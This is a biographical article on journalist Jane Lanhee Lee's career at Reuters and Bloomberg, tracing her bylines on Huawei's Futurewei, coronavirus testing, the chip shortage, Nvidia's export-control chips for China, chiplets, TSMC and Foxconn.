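# Jane Lanhee Lee: a technology journalist's career at Reuters and Bloomberg

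## Career in Korea, China and the United States before the semiconductor beat

Technology journalist Jane Lanhee Lee covered computing and semiconductors for Reuters from the San Francisco Bay Area, and has written for Bloomberg News since the second half of 2023. Both are news agencies, so readers may know her work from other outlets that republish it. She began covering chips regularly in early 2022, after more than two decades as a reporter.

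### The biography

The fullest public account of those decades is *Jane Lee, Reuters*, a three-sentence speaker biography that the chip industry association SEMI published for its 2023 strategy symposium. By then, Lee had reported on financial, economic, social and technology topics for 25 years. She had worked in South Korea, China and the United States for Reuters, Dow Jones Newswires, The Wall Street Journal, Forbes and the Associated Press (AP). She is a native speaker of English and Korean and is fluent in Mandarin and French.

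Counting back 25 years from the symposium puts the start of her career around 1997 or 1998, if that figure wasn't rounded. The five employers are listed without dates and can't be matched to countries. Reuters, where she worked at the time of the symposium, comes first, so the list may be in reverse chronological order, or it may have no order. The Dow Jones Newswires and Wall Street Journal entries could refer to a single job, since Dow Jones runs both. Searches under her name found no early stories from Dow Jones Newswires, The Wall Street Journal or Reuters in Shanghai, but this is weak evidence that she wrote none, because outlets that republish agency copy often drop the reporter's name.

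It is easy to confuse Jane Lanhee Lee's early AP stories with those of Jean H. Lee, a different journalist. The two women have similar first names and share a surname, an employer and two places of work. According to 38 North's *Jean H. Lee*, Jean Lee began at the Korea Herald in Seoul and then worked for AP in San Francisco, Seoul and Pyongyang, among other cities.

Lee's own views are even harder to find. SEMI's biography does not quote her. Her place among the symposium's speakers suggests that she addressed or moderated a session there, but the biography includes no remarks from the event. Her news stories do not show her views either, since the opinions in them belong to the people she interviewed.

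### Bylines as evidence

Dated stories carry her name from 2019 onwards. The Japan Times and iTnews, an Australian technology site, each list her stories on a page titled *Jane Lanhee Lee*. The lists are useful, but a byline (the credit naming a story's writer) is weaker evidence than it looks, as the earliest story on the Japan Times list illustrates.

In January 2019, Heather Somerville and Lee reported in *U.S. universities unplug from China's Huawei under pressure from Trump* (Somerville and Lee, 2019) that American universities were removing equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Lincoln Daily News, an Illinois site, ran the story on 24 January with both reporters' names at the top and a credit for two editors at the end. Four days later, the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News ran the same text as *Trump's new law forces US universities to dump Huawei equipment*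 (Reuters, 2019), without naming any reporter.

Even a full credit line does not show who did what, such as which reporter persuaded a source to talk and which wrote the opening paragraph. The dateline, the place name at the head of a story, is not necessarily where every contributor was. Republished copies can carry later dates; the Japan Times, for example, lists the Huawei story under 25 January. The lists are also incomplete, as the next story in the same line of reporting shows.

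### Huawei's research arm

The January story was about a defence law that President Trump had signed in August 2018. It barred recipients of federal funding from using equipment made by Huawei, its Chinese rival ZTE and several makers of audio and video gear, and universities had until August 2020 to comply. Somerville and Lee reported that Berkeley had removed a Huawei video-conferencing system and that the University of California's Irvine campus was replacing five pieces of equipment. The San Diego campus had gone further, suspending new funding and agreements with Huawei for at least six months, according to an internal memo that Reuters reviewed. The University of California had a lot at stake, having received $9.8 billion in federal money in the 2016–17 academic year.

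In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its "entity list", which bars a company from buying American parts without government approval. The following month Reuters reported how the listing had affected Futurewei, Huawei's US research subsidiary. The Japan Times republished the report in full as *Huawei's U.S. research arm builds separate identity, seeks university research deals* (2019). Futurewei had shut Huawei employees out of its offices, moved its own staff to a new computer system and told them to stop using Huawei's name or logo in communications, though Huawei would still own it. The two had previously been hard to tell apart because Futurewei had no brand or website of its own and its staff often introduced themselves as Huawei employees.

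The separation mattered because Futurewei was not on the entity list. The Commerce Department told Reuters that it could not legally add the company because it was American. Universities therefore had to decide for themselves whether to treat Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary, as Huawei. Berkeley had cut off funding and information exchange with the parent company in May. It also stopped taking Futurewei's money, but let researchers keep working with Futurewei employees who were US citizens or permanent residents, provided they promised in writing to keep certain sensitive information from Huawei. Stanford had paused new funding agreements with both companies in December 2018 but continued existing ones.

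Jim Banks, a Republican congressman from Indiana, thought no reorganisation could settle the matter. "Futurewei is Huawei," he told Reuters. John Ousterhout, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to the pause. His laboratory received $500,000 a year from Futurewei and had been discussing $2 million when he learned of it. He said Huawei might have done serious wrong, but thought universities "should not be a law enforcement tool". Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago, who had also lost Huawei funding, disagreed with Ousterhout. He thought computer scientists had to accept the kind of security risks physicists had long managed.

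The account of Futurewei's separation from Huawei, including the ban on logos, relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and an unnamed Futurewei employee, who may be one of the two. Futurewei's general counsel declined to comment, and Huawei's spokesman did not answer. The part about universities, including Berkeley's restrictions, is much better sourced. It cites written guidance from Berkeley's research chief, Randy Katz, as well as a named dean at Stanford and named professors.

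It is uncertain how much Lee contributed to this story. iTnews credits it to her alone, while Profit's *Huawei's US research arm builds separate identity* (2019), from Pakistan, credits only "Agencies". The Japan Times left the story off its list of her work and printed it with a New York dateline, although Lee's other Huawei story that year came from San Francisco. Other reporters may well have shared the byline. The text also varied between publications. In the Japan Times copy, Banks is proposing an amendment to a defence bill. In the copy published by The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news site, he has a separate bill, the Protect Our Universities Act, and a senator has just introduced another of the same name.

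Futurewei, Huawei's US research arm, laid off most of its staff a month later. The Business Standard's *Huawei's US research arm slashes more than 70% of workforce* reports that Huawei confirmed cutting more than 600 of 850 jobs. Reuters had broken the news from employees, one of whom spoke as he left the Silicon Valley campus, so a reporter was probably there. That reporter could plausibly have been Lee, since iTnews credits its version of the story to her, but the credit doesn't confirm it.

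Futurewei survived, but questions remained about who controlled it. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) asked a Futurewei vice president in San Jose about the company's relationship with Huawei, in a letter addressed to "Futurewei Technologies (Huawei R&D USA)".

### Coronavirus tests in two countries

In March 2020 Lee co-wrote a long Reuters report on why South Korea was testing so many more people for the coronavirus than the United States. KFF Health News' *We Acted Like An Army* credits Terhune, Levine, Jin and Lee. Both countries had detected their first case on the same day. According to Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a full copy of the report, South Korea had tested well over 290,000 people by mid-March, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea, with roughly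 52 million people, had tested about one person in 180, compared with one test for every 5,500 Americans.

The order in which each government acted explains this. On 27 January South Korean officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a conference room in Seoul's train station and promised them quick approval for a test. A week later they approved the first, from Kogene Biotech, and checked its quality afterwards by having laboratories repeat the government's results on an initial pool of patient samples. They approved a second company's test on 12 February. Officials hurried because a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, had killed 38 people and brought heavy criticism on the government of the day.

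American regulators reviewed tests before allowing laboratories to use them. On 4 February, the day South Korea announced Kogene's approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Within days some state laboratories were complaining of inconclusive results from a flawed component, and the CDC sent out no replacement kits until late February. Hospitals and universities could not simply use their own tests instead, because the emergency declaration of 31 January, meant to speed up the response, had increased scrutiny of tests they developed themselves. The CDC also insisted for weeks on narrow criteria for who should get a test. On 29 February the FDA finally let laboratories start using their own tests before it had finished reviewing them.

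The FDA had a reasonable case, which the reporters included. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, argued that wildly inaccurate results would be worse than having no tests. Alberto Gutierrez, who had run the agency's diagnostics office until 2017, described a real fear of opportunists selling bad tests in an emergency. A Korean laboratory expert, Lee Hyukmin, conceded that a kit approved in a week could not match one that had gone through a year of clinical trials. The two sides disagreed over whether inaccurate tests or delayed tests do more harm in the first weeks of an epidemic. The reporters fairly clearly favored the Korean approach, and later case counts fit that view. By 28 April, South Korea had 10,752 cases and the United States had more than a million. But testing was only one of several differences between the two responses, and the report cannot show how much of the gap it explains.

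Unlike the insiders at Futurewei, most of the people in this report are named, and two of them had attended the Seoul meeting. The reporters also obtained a letter of 24 February in which public laboratories pleaded with the FDA to let them use their own tests, and they watched a broadcast of a 3 February FDA conference on diagnostics at which the new virus came up only in passing. The credit does not show whether Lee, a native Korean speaker, handled any of the Korean interviews, and the Seoul dateline in The Japan Times' *Why South Korea trounced U.S. in race for coronavirus test* (2020) does not show that she was in Seoul.

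### Startups and the Holmes verdict

Lee's other bylines from these years suggest a general business beat in Silicon Valley. In 2020 she wrote about federal relief for Airbnb hosts, Honeywell's new drone business and Mercedes-Benz's plan to build cars on an Nvidia self-driving platform. In 2021 she turned to covering venture capital. iTnews lists her stories on funding rounds for the warranty company Extend ($334 million), the cybersecurity companies Exabeam ($258 million) and Snyk (US$300 million) and, in January 2022, the password manager 1Password ($858 million). The site marks only the Snyk figure as US dollars, so the others are probably in Australian dollars. In October 2021 she reported that companies making products such as concrete and diamonds from carbon dioxide had raised over $800 million that year, more than triple the 2020 figure.

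Her name is also on a report that The Japan Times ran on 4 January 2022 about the verdict on Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing startup Theranos. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her on three counts of defrauding patients who had paid for tests. Within five weeks iTnews was running Lee's stories on chip companies, and nearly everything published under her name since then has been about computing hardware.

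### Chips and the rules of October 2022

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The leading designers are two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, which have their chips made by contract chipmakers, or foundries, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at over 78 percent. Tung Chen-Yuan is Taiwan's representative to Singapore and has an interest in a high number, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review also says the chip supply chain is fragile because factories are concentrated on the island.

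Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The entity list, to which Huawei was added in 2019, restricts sales to named buyers. The controls that Washington set in early October 2022 were far broader because they restricted the product, effectively banning exports of the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. Nvidia expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to iTnews Asia's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip to Chinese customers*. The company responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. Lee (2022) revealed the first of these, the A800, that November in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*.

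The US government tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20. Before the controls, China accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2025 the government ordered Nvidia to stop selling the H20 too, but it relented in July. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025) reports that by August Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from some advanced chips sold in China.

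## Chips and AI hardware for Reuters in San Francisco, 2022 to 2023

### The turn to chips

On the iTnews list of Lee's work, the next three stories after her 1Password story of January 2022 are all from February and about chip companies. Her bylines show the order of the stories but not why her subject changed.

On 8 February, Lee and Horwitz reported in *SoftBank dumps sale of Arm over regulatory hurdles, to IPO instead* that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had given up selling the British chip designer Arm to Nvidia. Nvidia was to pay partly in shares, so the deal's value had risen with its share price, from about $40 billion to a peak of about $80 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission had sued to block the deal in December, arguing that it could hurt competition in chips for self-driving cars and in a new category of networking chips. Britain and the European Union were also examining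 the deal, and China had not approved it. SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit from Nvidia and planned to list Arm on a stock exchange.

Six days later AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx, which makes chips that customers can reprogram. Lee covered the purchase in *AMD closes record chip industry deal with estimated $50 billion purchase*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters that the two companies' products complemented each other and that AMD had stressed this to regulators. Nvidia would have had a harder time arguing that, since Arm licenses its designs to much of the industry, including Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung. Su called Arm an important partner of AMD. That week Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said his company would be interested in joining a consortium to own Arm.

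A reposted copy of Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), which Lee wrote with two colleagues, ends with a note that may be a rare description of her new beat. The note describes an unnamed author who covers computing, from semiconductors and the tools for making them to quantum computers, and has 27 years of experience in South Korea, China and the United States. This fits Lee, but the match is an inference. If the note is about her, her career began around 1996, slightly earlier than the SEMI biography suggests, and her former employers include the Asian Wall Street Journal and Reuters TV.

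### Chip supply

Five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lee looked at why American companies struggled to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. *The chip challenge* (Lee, 2022) describes how the Silicon Valley chipmaker Marvell tried to find out how one of its chips got into a Russian surveillance drone found in Lithuania in 2016. Marvell had shipped the chip, which cost less than $2, to a distributor in Asia in 2009. The distributor sold it to a broker that later went out of business, and Marvell could trace it no further.

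New US sanctions prohibited sales of even some of the most basic chips to certain Russian buyers. Marvell's experience suggests the ban would be hard to enforce. Chipmakers sell their most sophisticated processors directly to customers, but cheap chips often pass through several resellers. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights expected the industry to ship 578 billion chips in 2022, of which 64 percent, or about 370 billion, would be cheap "commodity" chips. Russia had accounted for less than 0.1 percent of world purchases before the sanctions, so even a small leak could matter.

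Besides the Marvell case, Lee cited Conflict Armament Research, a weapons-tracing group with EU and German funding, which had found chips from Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and others in Russian drones. Its deputy director of operations, Damien Spleeters, said the drones it examined had been unarmed, but that Russia was now flying armed versions of some of them in Ukraine. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, suggested giving each high-end chip a cryptographic key that would authenticate it and allow it to work. Lee pointed out that tagging and tracing might make a $2 chip prohibitively expensive. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought tracking every chip was beside the point because the sanctions only had to disrupt Russia's supply network.

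That summer she also covered the chip shortage, which was ending for some buyers and getting worse for others. On 29 June iTnews Asia ran her story about record reports of wire fraud among desperate chip buyers, and two weeks later another about the shortage turning into a glut. On 19 July, *How China became ground zero for the auto chip shortage* (Wu, Lee and Krolicki, 2022) reported that Chinese carmakers were still short of chips. It opened with Kelvin Pang, a Singapore trader who had 62,000 microcontrollers, chips that control functions such as a car's engine and transmission. The original buyer in Germany had paid $23.80 each. Pang wanted $375 each, almost 16 times as much, and said he had turned down $100.

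A Reuters survey of 100 car chips from the five leading manufacturers found that new orders took an average of 49 weeks, with a range of 6 to 198. The survey had no regional breakdown, so the claim that China was worse off than anywhere else depended on interviews with more than 20 people, including carmakers, brokers and experts at CATARC, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. CATARC's chief engineer said China imported 95 percent of the wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and did not expect to solve the problem within two or three years. Reuters corrected the story twice, once to remove a wrong reference to average order times and once because it had attributed a CATARC manager's statement to the head of the carmaker Nio.

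In a follow-up story on 3 August, Lee, Wu and Krolicki (2022) reported that the shortage had changed how carmakers bought chips. Carmakers, which used to leave chip buying to their suppliers, were now negotiating directly with chipmakers, committing to orders for longer and holding more stock. By one estimate the shortage had cut 13 million vehicles from production plans since the start of 2021. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, told an audience in Silicon Valley that no car executive had ever called him until the shortage was desperate. One then asked for 25 wafers, when Wei was used to orders for 25,000.

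Most of the people blaming carmakers in this story ran chip companies and stood to gain from the new terms. Thomas Caulfield of the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries said he would not add capacity unless customers committed to it. The chipmaker onsemi had already secured $4 billion in long-term agreements for its power chips. Volkswagen's Berthold Hellenthal broadly agreed with the chip executives, which gave the story some balance. He said the carmaker had understood that it was "a part of the semiconductor industry" and now had people working only on semiconductor strategy.

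### Computing hardware

Lee also covered the companies building and buying AI hardware. On 19 October 2022, iTnews ran her report that Oracle was adding tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to its cloud, and on 17 November it ran one about a "massive" deployment of Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft. (Both are Australian dates, so the originals may be a day older.) Cloud customers rent computing power, so they could use Nvidia's chips without buying any. Both reports came out within about six weeks after Washington restricted sales of such chips to China, and before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

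The list also includes Nvidia's smaller competitors. In August 2022 the American startup SiMa.ai began shipping a machine learning chip, which customers were testing. Cerebras, another AI chip startup, released open-source AI models in March 2023, saying it wanted to encourage collaboration. Chip companies usually leave models to their customers, but releasing some also lets a small company show what its hardware can train. Arm launched a new design for data centre chips in September 2022 to catch up with Intel and AMD, whose processors dominated that market.

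Quantum computers were a smaller part of Lee's beat. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both. In November 2022 Lee reported that IBM had launched its most powerful quantum computer, Osprey, with 433 qubits. More qubits allow larger calculations in principle, but qubits are prone to errors, so their number alone is a poor measure of what a machine can usefully do. A week earlier she had written about QuEra, a Boston company that was offering public access to its quantum computer through Amazon's cloud.

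### The A800 and H800

Lee's story about the A800, the first of the slowed-down chips Nvidia made for China, came out on 7 November 2022. The South China Morning Post credited Reuters with reporting it first.

The evidence came from Chinese websites. Lee reported that at least two major server makers, Inspur and H3C, were advertising machines with the A800, and that promotional material for one of the machines had previously named the A100. In August, Washington had barred Nvidia from selling the A100, a data centre chip, to Chinese customers without a licence. A Chinese distributor, OmniSky, had posted the A800's specifications, which allowed a comparison with the A100. Nvidia confirmed the A800's existence in response to Reuters' reporting. Inspur, H3C and OmniSky did not respond.

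Nvidia had reduced the speed at which one chip can send data to another, from 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 to 400 on the A800. The rules applied to rates of 600 and above. Nellis and Lee (2023) explained in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* that the ban covered only chips that also had high computing power. Nvidia could therefore get under the limit by slowing the connection, without reducing computing power.

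How much performance a buyer lost depended on how many chips it used. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers train it on many chips that have to keep exchanging results, and slower transfers leave them waiting longer. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together, and otherwise "a repackaged A100". He was going by specifications that Reuters had shown him, and the story includes no test of the chip.

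Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second half matters because a limit that customers could remove with software would be ineffective. Nvidia also said production had begun in the third quarter. Even if it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended in October, it was making the chip within weeks of the new rules, or possibly before them. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, which also declined to comment, so it is unclear from the story whether officials knew about the chip in advance. Nvidia had a strong reason to move quickly, as it had said the limits could affect about $400 million of sales to China in that quarter alone.

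The copy on Disruptive.Asia has a fuller credit line, which lists Lee as reporting from Oakland, with additional reporting by Josh Horwitz in Shanghai and Karen Freifeld in New York. The credit line doesn't show who found the Chinese listings.

On 21 March 2023 Stephen Nellis and Lee reported that Nvidia had also made an export version of its newer flagship chip, the H100. This time the company announced the export chip, the H800, itself and named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users, but it refused to say how the H800 differed from the H100. A chip industry source in China told Reuters that the H800's transfer rate was about half the H100's. By May Reuters had seen a specification sheet that put the rates at 400 gigabytes per second for the H800 and 900 for the H100. The A800's rate was also 400.

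Both chips remained legal to export without a licence for less than a year after the A800 story. In October 2023 Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* cited an unnamed American official as saying that new rules would block some chips just below the existing limits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then removed transfer speed from the test. The new rules restricted any chip that exceeded either the old limit on computing performance or a new limit on "performance density", meaning performance relative to the chip's area. BIS believed the slowed chips could offer "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

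In a filing dated 17 October, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the chips that would need a licence for China. The rule was supposed to take effect after 30 days, but Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that the government told Nvidia the following Monday that it applied immediately. Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong.

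Officials said the density limit would catch the two chips, according to Export Compliance Daily. But the A100 was already over the old performance limit, so if the A800 had as much computing power, removing transfer speed from the test would have been enough to catch it. The density limit looks more useful against whatever chip designers might try next.

### Did the rules slow China's AI industry?

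On 3 May 2023, Nellis, Lee and Josh Ye reported that US chip export controls were having "only minimal effects" on China's technology sector. Industry experts told Reuters that the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest American chips on some AI tasks, and that it could double some costs. The H800 was still an improvement on what Chinese companies had, and Tencent estimated that systems using it would train its largest AI model in four days instead of 11. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, said the AI companies he spoke to considered the handicap "relatively small and manageable".

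Part of the reason was that a company whose chips took twice as long over a job could pay for twice the computing time. An unnamed industry source said training a model might cost $20 million instead of $10 million. That would annoy Alibaba or Baidu but would not stop them. Researchers were also finding ways to make models smaller, which reduces the number of chips needed and the data passing between them. Naveen Rao, who ran MosaicML, a startup that helped customers run AI on limited hardware, said software could get around the speed limit, and he did not expect the limit to become a barrier for perhaps ten years.

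The reporters distinguished AI from supercomputing, where the rules seemed to work better. The controls also limited how well a chip could do extremely precise calculations, which military research needs but large language models mostly don't. Chip industry sources considered that limit effective.

The evidence on AI is weaker than the story's opening suggests. Nvidia was not yet shipping the H800 in high volumes, so the 10 to 30 percent figure and Tencent's four days were estimates of its performance. Rao's business was getting around this sort of limit, which gave him both expertise and a reason to sound confident. Cade Daniel, an engineer at the San Francisco startup Anyscale, said the restriction would have had much more impact if the industry still expected models to keep getting bigger.

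The story also included warnings that the effect would grow. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the gap between chips for China and chips for everyone else would widen quickly because training requirements kept doubling every six to 12 months. An unnamed chip executive who had discussed the rules with regulators said they were meant to avoid immediate disruption but degrade China's capability over time. "Minimal effects" is therefore best read as a finding about only the policy's first seven months.

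Opinion shifted within months of the October 2023 rules, which required a licence for the H800 and so removed much of the basis for the May finding. That November, Meyer (2023) wrote in *The U.S.'s efforts to stymie Chinese chip production are not watertight* that the controls were "clearly having a big effect", though perhaps less than the White House had hoped. By June 2024, Chinese AI companies were reportedly rationing their services because they didn't have enough chips (Lim, 2024, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*). Fast-growing demand can also cause a chip shortage, so the rationing doesn't measure the effect of the rules, but it does make it hard to describe the handicap as small by then.

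### Chiplets

On 13 July 2023, *Chip wars* (Lee and Baptista, 2023) examined how China might use chiplets to get more out of the chips it could make if it couldn't buy the machines to make the most advanced ones. Chiplets are small chips that manufacturers join closely together in one unit, a process called advanced packaging, so that they work as a single, more powerful chip. Their transistors don't have to get any smaller. Apple, Intel and AMD already used the technique in their more powerful products.

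Lee and Eduardo Baptista reported that zGlue, a struggling Silicon Valley startup, sold its patents on chiplet technology in 2021, and that 13 months later they were in the portfolio of Chipuller, a startup in Shenzhen. Using a patent database, the reporters counted 28 patents that zGlue had owned or that its inventors had produced. They also saw documents showing that the patents had first gone to North Sea Investment, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Chipuller's chairman, Yang Meng, confirmed this. He had invested in zGlue in 2015 and later also become its chairman.

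Yang said the sale had been transparent and legal. zGlue's lawyer had contacted the Commerce Department and CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign deals for security risks, about the sale to North Sea. But a Chipuller spokesperson said those discussions had not mentioned Chipuller or the possibility that a Chinese company would end up with the patents. That omission undercuts Yang's claim of transparency but doesn't make the sale illegal. Three lawyers who specialise in CFIUS cases said the committee would not necessarily have authority over a sale of patents alone, because that depends on whether the assets amount to a US business. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, said the case showed an "urgent need to reform CFIUS".

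The rest of the story relied on interviews, hundreds of patents, and dozens of Chinese procurement documents, research papers and policy papers. At least 20 local and central government policy documents mentioned chiplets, which had barely come up before 2021. Chinese companies had announced more than a dozen new or expanded factories over two years, worth over 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion). Military-affiliated laboratories had published six tenders for chips made with domestic chiplet technology. Huawei published more than 900 chiplet patent applications and grants in China in 2022, up from 30 in 2017, though such a total can count the same invention twice, once as an application and once as a grant.

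All this is good evidence that China was trying hard, but weaker evidence that the effort was working. About a quarter of the world's chip packaging and testing market was in China, but Yang acknowledged that the advanced part of it was "not very big". The export controls of October 2022 probably made an existing effort more urgent rather than causing it. The push began around 2021, and China's imports of packaging equipment peaked that year at $3.3 billion before falling to $2.3 billion in 2022. Charles Shi, an analyst at the brokerage Needham, called working around the restrictions with chiplets China's "grand strategy" and thought it might succeed.

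Semafor was still citing the count of policy documents in February 2024. By then Washington had introduced the density limit, which Digitimes described as aimed at the chiplet technology that Chinese companies wanted to develop. Splitting a large chip into several small ones could bring each piece under a limit on total performance, but it leaves each piece's performance relative to its area about the same.

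## Bloomberg from 2023: Taiwan, AI supply chains and cybersecurity

### The move

Lee's last known Reuters story, the chiplet investigation, came out on 13 July 2023. Her first known Bloomberg story, about talks between TSMC and the state of Arizona, came out on 19 September, so she changed employers in the ten weeks between. The Japan Times lists the September story under her name. BNN Bloomberg's *TSMC and Arizona Discussing Advanced Chip Packaging Investment* (2023) is the same story and confirms that Bloomberg issued it, but credits only "Bloomberg News".

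The dating therefore depends on whether the Japan Times credited the right reporter. It probably did, because the next story on its list, from early October, was also from Bloomberg. The earliest known story credited to both Lee and Bloomberg is a 12 November piece in Fortune, written with Bruce Einhorn, about satellites launched by Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones.

She probably moved to Taiwan as well. The September story covers what Arizona's governor said on a visit to Taipei, and the October one an exchange in Taiwan's legislature. In January 2024 she covered a dinner in Taiwan where Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, discussed the shortage of AI chips with TSMC executives. She also covered Computex, Taipei's annual computing trade show, in 2024 and 2025.

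A story from September 2024 is better evidence that Lee was based in Taipei, because it had nothing to do with her usual subjects. After pagers carrying a Taiwanese company's brand exploded in Lebanon, she reported that the company was blaming a little-known Hungarian manufacturer. An editor would be more likely to give that story to a reporter already in Taipei than to a chip reporter in San Francisco. This is an inference, since no staff page or personal dateline has turned up to confirm it.

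### TSMC abroad

The September 2023 story was about a gap in Washington's plan to bring chipmaking back to the United States. TSMC had committed $40 billion to two factories in Arizona, but Nvidia's AI chips also need advanced packaging, and TSMC did not have enough capacity for it even in Taiwan. Its chairman, Mark Liu, expected supplies to stay tight for another 18 months. Without U.S. packaging plants, the most advanced chips made in Arizona would have to be packaged abroad.

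Governor Katie Hobbs of Arizona said in Taipei that her state and TSMC were discussing adding chip packaging in Arizona. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a House hearing the same day that "all the special sauce is in the packaging" and that America needed several large plants. Bloomberg added Raimondo's remarks in an update, and The Japan Times (2023) printed a version without them.

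Hobbs, who had an interest in sounding optimistic, said the project was on schedule, though TSMC had already delayed the start of production at its first Arizona factory to 2025 because it lacked skilled labour. The story reported her claim and the delay one after the other. It also quoted her estimate that 12,000 builders, mostly Arizonans, were on the site every day.

In January 2024 Lee reported that the second factory was also delayed and would start operating in 2027 or 2028, not 2026 as TSMC had earlier said. TSMC had planned to make 3-nanometre chips there, but now said that US government incentives would help determine how advanced the factory would be. (Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) The grants were still unsettled, so this was partly a negotiating position.

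Japan was competing for the same investment. In November 2023 Lee reported that TSMC was considering a third Japanese plant, which would make 3-nanometre chips. The plan must have been at an early stage, because TSMC did not announce its second Japanese plant, to be built near the first in Kumamoto Prefecture, until February 2024. Later that month Lee wrote about Apple and Tesla veterans who were helping Japan design its own AI chips as an alternative to those of Nvidia and Arm. The Japanese government was spending $67 billion to regain a central role in semiconductors.

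TSMC's expansion has since slowed in Japan and grown in the United States. In June 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed worsening traffic for delays to the second Japanese plant, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Flags Delays in Japan Expansion While US Plans Advance* (2025). The Arizona plan had grown to three factories and more than $65 billion by May 2024, and is now $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. These totals are commitments, and TSMC may take much longer to spend the money than politicians would like. Wei had told President Trump that it would be "very, very difficult" to complete an earlier $100 billion expansion in five years.

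In May 2024, Lee reported that a Taiwanese government official had said TSMC's foreign investments were good for Taiwan. The official was responding to concerns among some people in Taiwan that factories abroad will weaken the island's own industry.

### Foxconn and the AI boom

Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, was the other company she wrote about most. She covered the company as its business changed. In January 2024, it warned of a fourth consecutive fall in quarterly sales, after a 5.4 percent drop in the last three months of 2023, according to NDTV's list of her work. Demand for consumer electronics was weak, and Apple accounted for more than half of Foxconn's revenue.

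AI helped Foxconn recover. AI chips must be built into servers, which are then mounted in racks and connected, and Foxconn already knew how to assemble electronics on a huge scale. By May 2024 Lee was describing its move into server racks and other equipment for AI data centres, and in July she reported that this business had driven up revenue. It had also helped the company's shares reach a price its founder had promised in 2016.

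Foxconn's other attempts to depend less on the iPhone were slower to produce results. Besides the satellites, Lee covered its electric vehicle business. In February 2025 Foxconn signalled interest in buying Renault's stake in Nissan. The next month it won its first major car-making client, Mitsubishi Motors, for a model aimed at Australia and New Zealand, but it was unclear when production would start.

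The Japan Times ran the feature *AI's $1.3 trillion future increasingly hinges on Taiwan* on 31 October 2024. The $1.3 trillion is probably a 2023 forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, for the generative AI market in 2032. The feature argued that the world depends on Taiwan for more than TSMC's chips, because thousands of businesses, executives and entrepreneurs rely on its combination of talent, cost and speed, which they can't find anywhere else. Lee had reported a blunter version of the idea from Computex that June, that anyone who wants AI needs Taiwan.

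The companies' results were good evidence for this. TSMC's quarterly revenue had just risen 39 percent, more than analysts expected, and Taiwan's stock market had outperformed Asia's other major exchanges over the previous year, led by TSMC and Hon Hai (Foxconn). But the boom does not show that customers would be unable to buy elsewhere if they had several years to prepare. TSMC's most advanced manufacturing is very hard to reproduce, while server assembly is easier to move, as Foxconn's factories in several countries suggest.

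In March 2025 Lee reported that Taiwanese electronics companies were shifting production to the United States faster than in previous years because Trump was threatening more trade barriers. In April she and two colleagues reported that Apple aimed to import most of the iPhones it sells in the United States from India by the end of 2026. Foxconn had been preparing for a similar shift. In November 2023 it announced another $1.6 billion for construction in India.

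### Huawei's suppliers, Rain AI and Arm

In early October 2023, Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei with a little-known network of chip plants across southern China. The Japan Times lists the follow-up about the Taiwanese government's response under Lee's name, but nothing shows that she worked on the original investigation.

The report was awkward for Taiwan, where a presidential election was three months away. China claims the island and threatens it with military action, yet companies from Taiwan's most important industry seemed to be helping China get around American sanctions. Huawei had also just alarmed Washington by releasing a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Daily Maverick's copy of the follow-up, *Taiwan to probe suppliers helping Huawei with China chip plants* (2023), reports that the economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, agreed to an investigation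 after a legislator from the governing party asked for one, with a preliminary report within a month.

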